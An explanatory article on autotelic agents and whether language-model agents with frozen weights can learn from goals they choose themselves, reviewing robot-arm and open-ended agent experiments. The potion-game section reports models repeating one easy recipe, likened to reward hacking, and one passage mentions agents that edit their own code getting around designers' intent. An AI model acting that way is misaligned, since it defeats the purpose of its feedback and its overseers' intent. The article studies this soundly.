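# Frozen-weight language-model agents and the autotelic link between goals and learning

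## What is an autotelic agent, and how are its goals tied to its learning?

An autotelic agent is an artificial agent that sets its own goals and pursues them. The adjective combines the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). It comes from developmental AI, a field that draws on how children learn for ideas about how machines might learn. Infants spend a lot of time on things nobody asked them to do, and in the process they learn to crawl, grasp and talk. Researchers in developmental AI write programs, mostly controllers for simulated robots, that learn in a similar way. Each program picks a goal, tries to reach it, checks the result against the goal and adjusts itself so that later attempts go better.

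Language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also choose their own projects if someone leaves them running without a task. But they usually cannot adjust themselves afterwards, because the numbers that make up a deployed model stay fixed while people use it. Researchers disagree about whether the word "autotelic" still fits such a system.

### A robot arm and two cubes

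*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that controls a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes. The agent can only move the gripper in three dimensions and set how wide it opens. It works in short episodes, and the scene resets after each one. Before each episode, the agent picks a kind of goal: move the gripper to a point in space, push a cube to a spot on the table, carry a cube to a point in the air, or stack one cube on the other.

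Suppose the agent picks stacking early on. Its movements are still close to random, so it fails, as it does in many later attempts. In the run that the researchers plot in detail, the agent learned to steer the gripper, then to push, but made almost no progress on carrying or stacking until about 35,000 episodes in, when it began to learn those too. Nobody set this order in advance; the agent tracked how often it succeeded at each kind of goal and used that record to guide its practice.

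### Goals, policies, skills and competence

Later work takes the term "autotelic" from *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020). The survey defines a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*). *z* is a compact description of an outcome, such as the coordinates of the target spot in a pushing task. *R* is a function that measures whether the agent has reached that outcome, or how close it is.

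"Stack the cubes" becomes a goal only once someone has defined what counts as success. For pushing, the arm's success test returns 0 if the cube is within 0.05 units of the target and −1 if it isn't. The stacking test also requires the gripper to be some distance away, because otherwise an arm that merely held one cube above the other would pass.

Goals can also be more abstract than coordinates. In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) describe DECSTR, an agent that works with three blocks and represents any scene as nine yes-or-no facts about which pairs of blocks are close together and which blocks are above which. A goal is one setting of those nine facts, and 35 settings are physically possible. The agent rewards itself when the scene matches the goal it chose. After DECSTR has spent a first period alone, a simulated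 partner sometimes helps by starting the scene with blocks already stacked or with one in the gripper. With enough practice, DECSTR reliably builds pyramids and towers of three blocks, according to *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021).

Goals can also be expressed in ordinary language. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* that a sentence can leave out irrelevant details. An agent with the goal "go to the garden" would not waste time trying to reproduce the colour of the sky, as it might if its goal were a picture of the garden. An agent can also combine words it knows into goals it has never encountered.

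A policy is a function that takes an agent's current state and a description of its goal and returns an action. The survey writes it as Π. The robot arm uses a single neural network as its policy for all its goals, so practice at pushing can improve carrying. A skill is a goal together with a policy that reaches it, so changing the policy also changes the agent's skills, for better or worse.

Competence is the agent's success rate at a given goal, which the agent has to estimate because it can't observe it directly. In about a tenth of its episodes, the arm tests itself without the usual random variation in its movements. It estimates its competence as its success rate over the latest 300 tests of a given kind. Its learning progress, the change in competence over time, is that rate minus the rate over the previous 300 tests.

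In ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), the reward function normally belongs to the environment, whereas an autotelic agent has its own, along with a mechanism for drawing goals (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022, *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*). Curiosity alone does not make an agent autotelic. Some programs reward themselves for reaching surprising or novel situations, and these explore a great deal, but they have no representation of an outcome they are trying to bring about. The survey classes their motivation as knowledge-based, since it concerns prediction, and reserves "autotelic" for agents whose motivation is competence-based and concerns control.

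### The algorithm, step by step

In their survey, Colas and colleagues write the whole procedure as one loop. The agent starts with an empty memory and a randomly initialized policy.

At the start of each pass, the agent observes the positions of the gripper and the cubes. It then samples a goal, such as pushing a cube to the left edge of the table. Its policy chooses one movement after another, with that goal held constant, until the episode ends. The agent stores the episode as a list of steps, each consisting of the situation before a movement, the movement itself and the situation after it. The list contains no rewards, and the next part of the procedure depends on their absence.

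The agent then draws a batch of old and new steps from memory and relabels them in hindsight. Suppose it was trying to move the cube to the left edge, but the cube ended up near the right-hand corner. The episode teaches it little about reaching the left edge, so the agent replaces that goal with the outcome it got and learns from the episode as a successful attempt at reaching the corner. The robot arm does this with 80% probability for each step it trains on. It can also reuse steps across kinds of goal. For example, if a cube slid across the table while the arm was trying to stack it, the arm can use that episode to learn pushing.

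The agent then runs its own success test on the relabelled steps to calculate the rewards it would have received if it had been pursuing the new goal from the start. An ordinary reinforcement learner couldn't do this, because it receives rewards only for what it actually experienced and has no access to the function that produces them. The agent uses the new rewards to update its policy. In practice, it changes the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine what the network computes, so that movements that led to the goal become more likely in similar situations.

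The agent may also update three parts of its goal system. It may revise its goal representation. For example, an agent that works from camera images can learn a compressed code for scenes and use points in that code as targets. It may revise its reward function, for instance by learning from described examples to recognize when a sentence such as "grow any blue object" has come true. It may also revise its goal sampler, so that the next pass draws from a different mix of goals. When the loop stops, the agent has a repertoire of skills, which consists of a trained policy and the goals that policy can reach.

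Most systems leave some of this out. Engineers wrote the robot arm's goal descriptions and success tests by hand, and its agent updates only its policy and its goal sampler. The survey applies "autotelic" to any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals, but elsewhere it also requires autotelic agents to learn to master those goals, which leaves room for disagreement about what the word requires. There is less doubt about actual practice. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), looking back over this line of work, notes that such methods have agents practise their own goals and typically change a policy through optimization.

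### A link that runs both ways

Goals shape learning because they determine what experience the agent collects. A robot arm that never tries to stack cubes will seldom get one on top of another, so its memory will hold few steps that could improve its stacking. Relabelling lets the agent learn much more from the experience it has, but it can only reinterpret things that happened.

Learning shapes goals through the sampler. The robot arm gives each kind of goal *i* a probability of

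*p*(*i*) = *ε*/*N* + (1 − *ε*) × |*LP*(*i*)| / Σ |*LP*(*j*)|

where *N* is the number of kinds of goal, *LP* is learning progress, the sum runs over all of them, and *ε* is the share of choices that the agent spreads evenly. The even share keeps it checking on goals that show no progress at present, in case they have become learnable. The rest goes to goals in proportion to how fast competence is changing. The bars around *LP* mean that a fall counts as much as a rise, so a skill that starts to decay draws practice back to itself.

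This happened in the run described above, when around episode 80,000 the arm began to fail at carrying, which it had mastered earlier. Neural networks often lose one skill while training on another, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The drop counted as a large change in competence, so the agent became more likely to choose carrying and practised it again. Because nobody can trigger forgetting on cue, Colas and colleagues also disrupted agents deliberately, shifting the arm's perception of one cube by 0.05 units partway through training. Agents that followed learning progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while those that picked among the kinds of goal at random needed 78,000.

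The difference is even clearer when some goals are impossible. The researchers added cubes that moved at random outside the arm's reach, so the arm could never push them. With four achievable kinds of goal and seven impossible ones, an agent that chooses at random should spend about seven elevenths of its practice on impossible goals. The agent that chose goals by learning progress learned to mostly avoid them, and its advantage grew with their number.

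The order in which an agent learns skills also depends on its own history. In five separate runs, the agent always learned reaching first and pushing second, but it learned carrying and stacking in either order, or together. A few lucky successes at carrying or stacking raised the agent's measured progress on that skill, so it practiced the skill more and succeeded more often.

The two directions of the link are not equally important, though. The agents that chose goals at random, without regard to progress, were slower to recover and easier to distract, but they still learned because pursuing any goal produced experience that changed the policy. Without policy updates, the sampler would have no progress to follow.

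Some agents instead prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, on the theory that these are the ones they are about to master, and others prefer goals unlike any they have reached. A known weakness of preferring intermediate difficulty is that if success depends on chance, like a coin toss, the agent will always succeed about half the time and so will keep choosing that goal. Choosing goals by learning progress is supposed to avoid this, since the success rate at a coin toss doesn't change, but it works only as well as the agent can measure change.

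### Learning progress in numbers

Suppose an agent has three goals. Between two periods of testing, its competence stays at 0.95 on goal A, rises from 0.30 to 0.50 on goal B, and stays at 0 on goal C. The agent has mastered A and is improving at B, but C is too hard for it.

If the agent makes 20% of its choices uniformly and 80% based on progress, the uniform part gives each goal 0.2/3, or about 6.7%. Only B shows any progress, so it also gets the other 80%, for a total of about 87% of the practice. Out of 300 attempts, 260 go to B and 20 each to A and C. The robot arm made 40% of its choices uniformly, which would give B about 73% in this example.

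Suppose that A's competence had fallen from 0.95 to 0.75 while B made the same gain as before. Both changes are 0.20 in size, so A and B get about 47% each. DECSTR uses a slightly different rule, which multiplies progress by the room left for improvement (one minus competence). That gives 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 for A and 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 for B, so B would get twice as much practice as A.

If the policy is fixed and the scene and goals stay the same, the agent's chance of success at each goal is constant. At B, for example, it stays at 0.30 however often the agent tries. True progress is therefore zero for all three goals, so the second half of the formula divides zero by zero and only the uniform choice is left.

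But the agent can only estimate its competence from counts of successes, which vary by chance. If it has a 50% chance of reaching a goal and tries 20 times in each period, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of √(0.25/20 + 0.25/20), or about 0.16. A chance difference of 16 percentage points is therefore not unusual, and because the formula ignores the sign, it counts as progress whether the success rate rises or falls. With the same number of tries, the standard error is about 0.07 for a goal the agent reaches 95% of the time and zero for one it never reaches. So a frozen agent that followed this rule would drift towards goals of middling difficulty and away from hopeless ones, and its choices could look much like a learning agent's curriculum even though it learned nothing.

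The same noise affects agents that learn. With 20 tries per period, B's real gain of 0.20 is only about 1.3 standard errors, which is hard to tell from luck. With 300 tries per period, as for the robot arm, it is about five. Longer windows also delay the estimate, and Colas and colleagues concede that their estimator can keep the agent practising things it has already mastered, or make it slow to notice that something has become learnable. Over enough periods, a learning agent can be distinguished from a frozen one because its gains add up, while the frozen agent's random changes cancel out.

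### The language-model agent

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its weights, which are billions of numbers. The text it receives at a given moment is its context. To turn a model into an agent, a program calls it repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes, such as running code or opening a file, and adds the results to the context for the next call. The model, this program, the tools and any stored memory make up the agent system.

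A frozen model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how large language models are usually trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. Developers collect feedback and release improved versions, but they train those separately. One reason most language-model agents run frozen, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that write their own skills, is the large amount of data and computing power that continual updates take. But freezing is a convention, and Downes's *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) comments on a research model that departs from it.

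Classic autotelic agents also have periods when they don't learn. When experimenters measured the robot arm's competence from outside, they held its policy fixed and kept the test episodes out of its training data. A deployed language model normally runs in this fixed state, which was only an interruption for the arm.

A session is a stretch of activity that shares one context, and the context is lost when the session ends. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that for agents doing long jobs, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". To carry information over, an agent needs persistent memory, meaning files or databases that it writes and that survive the session.

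A language model can have persistent memory without any change to its weights. Anthropic's Claude can seem to remember a returning user because the system has stored facts from earlier chats in a separate database, which the model can consult much as it would an attached file, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Telling a model during a chat that it did well does not change its weights either.

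In the strictest case, a language-model agent running the classic autotelic loop has frozen weights, no persistent memory, and a context that the program clears after every attempt.

| Step | What remains when nothing can be updated |
|---|---|
| Observe | Intact. The model reads the state of its surroundings through its tools. |
| Sample a goal | Intact, but from the same distribution of goals every time the situation is the same. |
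| Act | Intact. |
| Store the experience | Lost when the program clears the context. |
| Relabel in hindsight | The model can remark that it achieved something other than it intended. No later attempt benefits. |
| Compute internal rewards | The model can judge its own success. The judgement has nothing to act on. |
| Update the policy | Lost. |
| Update the goal representation | Lost. |
| Update the reward function | Lost. |
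| Update the goal sampler | Lost. |

A language model with frozen weights can still choose goals and attempt them, perhaps very well. It starts with abilities that a robot arm with random settings lacks, so its first attempt at a self-chosen goal may succeed where the arm would need tens of thousands of attempts. It can also come up with varied goals, since its output is partly random. But in this strict case, it is no better prepared for its hundredth attempt than it was for its first.

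Few real agent systems are this bare, and whether the lost steps can be restored depends on what counts as the agent. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the model's policy as π with two inputs, the weights *θ* and the context *c*. Experience can alter future behaviour by changing either one. With *θ* frozen, the model remains the same function, but its output still depends on *c*. If "policy" means the rule by which the whole agent system acts, a system that changes what goes into *c* changes its policy.

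### Four places to keep a change

The nearest place to keep what the agent learns is its context. As long as a session lasts, the record of the agent's attempts and their results stays there, and the agent can use it in its next attempt. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a model with nine billion weights 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. Replaying the model's earlier attempts and their results in its context, with the weights frozen, raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. They scored each task before the model had any experience of it, so the gain had to come from earlier tasks. However, the tasks came from benchmarks, and the model did not choose them. Context is also finite, so old experience takes up room that new experience could use.

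Notes last longer, because an agent can write down what it found and a later session can read it. Anthropic describes doing this for long programming jobs, with one session leaving structured documents for the next. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) states that experience can affect a frozen model's decisions only through the context supplied to it. A note therefore has no effect until something selects it and adds it to the context. If that selection is wrong or comes at the wrong time, the agent doesn't benefit from what it learned.

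An agent can also store procedures, as written instructions or working code, in a skill library. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) distinguishes procedural knowledge in the model's weights from procedural knowledge in the agent's code. It warns that letting an agent write to its own code is riskier than letting it record facts or events, because the agent may introduce bugs or get around what its designers intended. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) likewise treats stored skills as procedural memory outside the weights. An advantage of code over written instructions is that once the model calls a script, it runs whether or not the model could have reproduced the steps, so part of the competence lies outside the model. This is less clear for written instructions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, observes that these systems often store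 facts, records of events and procedures as the same kind of text entry, distinguished only by a tag.

Storing procedures has a precedent in developmental robotics. Before neural networks became dominant, many autotelic agents kept a population of controllers, small programs for moving the robot, each stored with the outcome it had produced. One of these agents, MACOB, varied its past controllers and tried them again, and it also chose among kinds of goal by learning progress. It learned largely by adding to a store. The classic loop doesn't require a policy to be stored in a network's weights, although most later systems store it there.

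The last place is the weights. Weight training changes the model's parameters from experience, through fine-tuning on examples or reinforcement learning. It is the closest match to the policy update in the classic loop, and some autotelic agents contain language models that they train this way. What the model learns takes up no room in the context and needs no retrieval. But training takes substantial resources, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another. The changes are also hard to inspect because, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, a model's knowledge is spread over billions of parameters. A mistaken note can be deleted, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

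## What does a model with frozen weights do when it picks its own goals?

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six language models no task and recorded what they did. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each ran three times with its weights frozen.

A run lasted ten cycles. In each cycle the model reasoned in text, used tools if it chose to, read the results and wrote a final response. The program then immediately called it again. The model's context still held everything it had written and read, and the final response served as a private note to the next cycle. The model could also save, search and delete memories in a database, and send messages to a human operator, who replied but usually didn't start a conversation. It had no other tools, so it couldn't run code.

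The instructions told the model "You have no external task and can do what you want", and their general part ended with "Enjoy!" But they weren't entirely neutral, because they also described the model as an agent designed for continuous exploration and told it that it had to choose what to explore.

### Three patterns of activity

In seven of the runs, the model set itself a project and worked through it, a pattern Szeider calls systematic production. In one run, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, which find good routes by following scent trails. Within five cycles it had proposed a variation on an existing ant-inspired algorithm, with a "negative pheromone" that marks routes to avoid. It worked out the mathematics for a toy case and wrote a Python program to test the idea. Since it couldn't run the program, it traced the execution in text and found four bugs.

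In four runs, the model experimented on itself (methodological self-inquiry). For example, a Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator about predictability in complex systems. Instead, it first read its stored notes about itself.

In the other seven runs, the agents turned to philosophy, mostly about the model's own nature (recursive conceptualization). One Claude Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. It moved on to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness, and ended with the value of finite things after the operator mentioned being mortal.

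| Model | Systematic production | Self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The pattern depends heavily on the model. A later lecture, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026), describes the behaviour as "stable and model-specific". However, each model was run only three times, and the listed temperatures were all between 0 and 0.2. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and low settings tend to make runs of the same model resemble each other. The operator's replies also steered some runs. The Gemini agent asked the operator what its purpose was, and the Opus agent turned from loose analogies to scientific theories after the operator challenged one of the analogies.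 Claude Sonnet sent the operator about eight messages per run on average, while o3 sent fewer than one.

This design could not have shown an agent getting better at its goals. Szeider measured how much the agents wrote, how often they used their memory and what kind of project they pursued, but not whether they succeeded. Many of the projects had no test of success. The o3 agent predicted that its penalty signal would lead to fewer failures, but nobody ran the program to test this.

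The Gemini agent's attempt to predict itself comes closest to a goal with a success test. After the prediction failed, the agent replaced it with a broader one, that its next first action would involve reflection rather than a message. The broader prediction was easier to get right, and the run ended before the agent could check it. Szeider describes the replacement as learning from a failed experiment, but one failed prediction and one untested prediction are not enough to calculate a success rate or a change in it.

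The experiment's setup may also explain why these agents were so busy. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) placed ten models in folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's plan for covering its wards. The prompts included "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." In 1,800 runs with open-ended prompts, the agents nearly always read the records, but 80.3% of the runs were idle, meaning that the agent wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time. Across the whole study, agents spent more than a quarter of their turns re-reading files.

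Results again varied more between models than between prompts. The share of open-ended runs that produced any document or self-chosen task ranged from 0% for one model to 90% for another, though over half of that second model's runs produced only boilerplate. When Kozachek and Srivastava compared these runs with runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder, the models ranked similarly by how often they produced something (a rank correlation of 0.79).

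Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. In the one that gave it a notebook and an operator to talk to, it theorized about its own nature or ran experiments on itself. In the other, where it worked with public-service files, it produced something in about a third of its open-ended runs, typically by reading each file once, writing a single summary and stopping. So a frozen model's disposition seems to be a tendency to do certain things in certain surroundings, and new surroundings can greatly change its projects without any learning.

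### Choosing tasks it can already do

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, a routine closer to the autotelic loop. At the start of each run, the agent proposes a task based on its long-term memory. It then writes code, runs it and reads the output, repeating these steps until it has solved the task, and stores a summary in a file. Before the next run, the program clears everything except what the agent saved in files. Szeider's agents, by contrast, kept their whole history in context, so each of their runs was a single session.

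The agent solved its own tasks very well but was less good at choosing them. In a series of unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a Celsius-Fahrenheit converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that test for perfect numbers or squares. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to the model's training data, where such stock programming exercises are common.

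An agent that chose goals by learning progress, as the robot arm did, would soon have stopped choosing tasks this easy. The Qwen agent's routine did not estimate how difficult a task would be for the agent or whether practice would help.

The agent also sometimes proposed the same task again in the next run, because it had not recorded finishing the task or had recorded the result without the task. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks when they encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. This record lets the agent see what it has already done, which changes the goals it picks. The study did not measure whether the record also helps the agent reach those goals.

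The agent lost user feedback for a similar reason. When a user occasionally asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice sensibly but didn't write the request down, so the adjustment soon disappeared. Unlike the robot arm, which stored every episode automatically, the Qwen agent had to decide what to save, and Nachkov and colleagues doubt that anyone had trained the model to do this. They propose training future agents to manage their memory and choose suitable tasks.

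All of this evidence is qualitative. The researchers give no counts of repeated tasks, and they tested only one small model, with about four billion weights. The prompt also made a large difference. The agent looked through the files around it only when the instructions encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones.

### A game with six goals

To find out whether choosing goals leads to learning, researchers have to test the agent on goals it didn't choose. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) did this with a game about alchemy in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. In each trial, the player chooses one of six potions, picks the ingredients one at a time, and then sees a full or empty flask. Each potion needs two or four ingredients in a particular order. The player can see how many it needs but has to find the order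 by trial and error. The recipes never change, and some share hidden parts, so solving one can help with another.

The player first tries each potion twice on instruction, then has 144 trials with a free choice of potion. Next, the player takes a surprise test, which involves making each of the six potions four times, along with two new ones whose recipes follow from the others. The test is needed because a player can get a perfect score in the free trials by finding one recipe and repeating it. The player is offered no reward for learning the recipes.

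The researchers compared 175 people who played the game on a screen with five models that each played a text version 50 times. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth, Centaur, was fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The program added each trial's result to the next prompt, so the models could learn from the whole game so far.

Besides success rates, Molinaro and colleagues measured how often a player chose the same potion twice in a row and how evenly the player spread its choices. They measured evenness with entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) ln *p*(*i*), where *p*(*i*) is the share of free trials spent on potion *i*. Entropy is 0 if the player always chooses the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, if it chooses all six equally often. The table gives averages.

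| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in free trials | 40% | 70% | 87% | 68% | 7% | 26% |
| Success in the surprise test, six known potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 94% | 93% | 35% |
| Entropy of choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.41 |
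| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 88% | 62% | 63% |

GPT-5 succeeded more than twice as often as people in the free trials but scored about a third as high as they did on the test. In its median run, it chose one easy potion for almost the whole game and nearly always made it correctly. A player who knows only one of the six recipes will get 1/6 of the test right, or 17%, which was the median score for each of GPT-5, Qwen3, Claude and Centaur.

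Molinaro and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, in which a system collects positive feedback in a way that defeats the purpose of the feedback. The comparison may be a little harsh, because the prompt said that the player creates potions by combining ingredients, and a player who thought the point of the game was to fill flasks would do well to stick to one recipe. But the people weren't told to learn all the recipes either, and most of them still spread their efforts, while most of the models, equally free to choose, made choices that taught them little.

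Claude Sonnet 4.5 was as repetitive as GPT-5 but usually less successful. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list most often, and in its median run it never made a potion correctly during the free trials. When the researchers renamed the potions as acrobatic moves without changing the structure, its average success rate rose from 7% to 45%, but it still chose the same goal as last time in 96% of trials.

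Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It moved between potions about as often as people did, learned nearly all the recipes and remembered them in the test, although its 50 runs varied less than people did. Choosing varied goals wasn't enough to learn the recipes, since Centaur spread its choices almost as evenly as Gemini and learned very little.

Some of this could be because GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort. When prompted to reason step by step, it succeeded in 99% of free trials but still scored only 32% in the test, and its goals varied even less. Qwen3 improved more. It repeated its last goal 69% of the time instead of 94%, and its test score doubled to 38%. Asking the models to act like student participants made little difference.

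The researchers also limited the models' view of the game to between 12 and 120 of its 188 trials. With less of the record in their context, most models did worse in the free trials, the test or both, but their choice of goals barely changed.

A later check used a newer model, GPT-5.4, which played the game on a web page as the people had. It succeeded in 27% of free trials and 18% of test trials, and it chose the same potion as in the previous trial 84% of the time. GPT-5 had repeated what worked, but GPT-5.4 tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether they worked or not. The researchers call this check exploratory. GPT-5.4 also had to read the screen and click in the right places, so some of its failures may be unrelated to its choice of goals.

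### Many sessions from the same starting point

Suppose someone runs one of these agents a hundred times and wipes everything between runs. The project it pursues in each run is a draw from a probability distribution *P*(project | *θ*, *c*₀), where *θ* is the model's weights and *c*₀ is its starting context, including the prompt and whatever it finds around it. Neither changes between runs, so the hundred projects are independent draws from the same distribution, and their order carries no information. The hundredth project may be better than the first, but only by chance.

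That conclusion follows from the setup alone. Experiments show that the distribution is quite narrow for many models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found signs of stable dispositions in 20 models. The researchers let models write about whatever they liked, turned some of that writing into questions, and mixed these with real questions that people had posted online. When models then had to choose which of two questions to answer, nearly all of them preferred the ones based on free writing to every other category, so their choices matched the subjects they wrote about freely.

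More randomness may not widen the range of actions by much. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) reports that eight models in a simple loop soon settled into repeating the same kinds of action, with repetition averaging 96.5% over five-day windows. In a comparison of two temperature settings, repetition stayed at about 96% at the higher setting, and both settings produced 11 categories of action.

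A model's list of projects can keep growing while the distribution it picks from stays fixed. If it has 20 kinds of project in its repertoire and picks one each session with equal probability, the expected number of different kinds after *n* sessions is 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), or about 4.5 after five sessions, 8 after ten and 16 after thirty. Somebody reading the log would keep seeing new interests, although nothing about the agent had changed. *Is this machine playing?* tracks a similar count for agents on a simulated island, but those agents kept memory files between hourly resets, so their lists could also have grown because of what they remembered.

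A change in the topics an agent chooses can mislead in the same way. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes development runs in which an agent had to propose its own research topics. In one run, 7 of its 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication, apparently because the instructions had set similar limits on the run itself. In a later run, 14 of 15 concerned problems in society, and the agent went on to study the monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water. The model and the environment were the same in both runs, but the researchers had rewritten the instructions in between, so the shift doesn't show that the agent had outgrown its earlier interests.

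So a sequence of projects across sessions is not by itself development if each session starts from the same point. Within a session, the o3 agent's later cycles built on its earlier ones, and Gemini learned its recipes from the results of earlier trials, although its next run of the game started from nothing. A file that survives the session also changes *c*₀, so later sessions draw from a different distribution.

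Rising success on a fixed set of goals, from early sessions to late ones, would count against the claim that an agent is only sampling fixed dispositions. The experimenter would have to set the goals, because an agent that chooses its own can raise its success rate by choosing easier ones. Projects that build on earlier ones would also count against the claim. To check for this, the experimenter could give readers the sessions in random order and see whether they can restore the sequence. If they can, and the agent was meant to start afresh each time, something must have carried over or changed between sessions, perhaps a leftover file, an edited prompt or an update to the model by its provider. If the agent has a memory, the experimenter could delete it and see whether the improvement disappears.

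*OpenLife* (2026) has some evidence of change over time. Its six long-running agents keep persistent records, and their unprompted writing became easier to tell apart over weeks or months of activity. The agents run on four different models, which could explain why they differ but not why the difference grew. The growth could come from their records, or from changes the researchers made to the system during that time, such as giving the agents an income of $15 a day. Two pairs of agents each share a model, so comparing the agents within each pair would be more informative. That comparison still wouldn't show whether the agents became more competent.

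Most of the models in these experiments are now old. The versions in Szeider's runs date from April to August 2025, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, was no longer available from Kozachek and Srivastava's provider when they ran an additional condition. Newer models may choose more ambitious projects and explore more evenly, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the potion game, though GPT-5.4 did not. Wang and colleagues found that preferences become stronger and more consistent as models become more capable, so newer models might well have steadier dispositions than these.

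## Is adaptation within a context learning?

At the start of the potion game, Gemini 2.5 Pro knew none of the recipes. By the end it could make nearly every potion, although its weights had stayed the same. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning improvement that comes from information in the context, with no change to the weights. Some count it as learning by definition. *Nested Learning* (2025), for example, defines it as a model's ability to adapt itself to a given context and learn from it. Other researchers think the model only uses what it learned in training.

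Whether adaptation within a context counts as learning matters for autotelic agents because an agent system with frozen weights and no memory files has no other way to learn. If it does count, the link between goals and learning holds in such an agent for as long as a session lasts.

### Networks that learn with fixed weights

Networks that learn without changing their weights are much older than language models. Cotter and Conwell published *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn* in 1990 and proved a general theorem a year later. *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks* (Younger and Redd, 2010) describes the theorem as showing that every network that learns by changing its weights has an equivalent that can learn the same things with fixed weights. The equivalent network has to be recurrent, which means it feeds some of its own signals back into itself, so that a value can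 keep circulating. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not how to build it.

*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) uses a single connection to illustrate how a network with fixed weights can learn. Normally the connection multiplies its input by a weight, and a separate learning rule computes a new weight from the input, the output, the error and the old weight. In the equivalent network, a small subnetwork with fixed weights carries out the learning rule, and a unit that multiplies two signals replaces the connection. The old weight becomes a signal circulating in a loop, so the network stores what it learns in its signals.

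In Younger and Redd's optical hardware, the weights are patches of grey that dim a beam of light. Changing the patches takes milliseconds, whereas the light signals change in nanoseconds, so Younger and Redd encoded a learning algorithm in the patches and then kept them fixed. One of their networks, with 33 neurons, could use feedback on its errors to learn to act as any of 14 logic gates, and needed about 21 steps in the run they plot. They note that the weights could be on 35 mm film.

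They built that network by hand, but Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) had already found, in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, that ordinary training can produce a learning procedure. They trained a recurrent network on long sequences of examples, each generated by a different mathematical function. At every step, the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. Because the function changed with each sequence, training could reduce the error only by making the network better at working out the current function from the examples so far. In the hardest test, the functions were quadratics in two variables with six random coefficients, and the trained network could approximate a new one after about 35 examples. The researchers reset the network's activity after each sequence, so it started on every function from scratch.

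*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such a system as having two loops. The outer loop is training, which shapes the weights. The inner loop is the learning procedure that training produces. It runs in the network's changing activity and can continue after the weights are frozen.

In meta-reinforcement learning, the inner loop learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on a game with two levers, each of which pays out with its own hidden probability. A good player tries both levers, works out which pays more often and then mostly sticks to that one. The network trained on 20,000 pairs of levers, with 100 pulls for each pair, and then played 300 new pairs with its weights frozen. It lost less by choosing the worse lever than two standard algorithms designed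 for this problem, though more than the optimal strategy. (These results come from the best five of 100 training configurations.) When the researchers hid the rewards from the network, it did no better than chance, so its improvement within each game depended on the results of its own actions.

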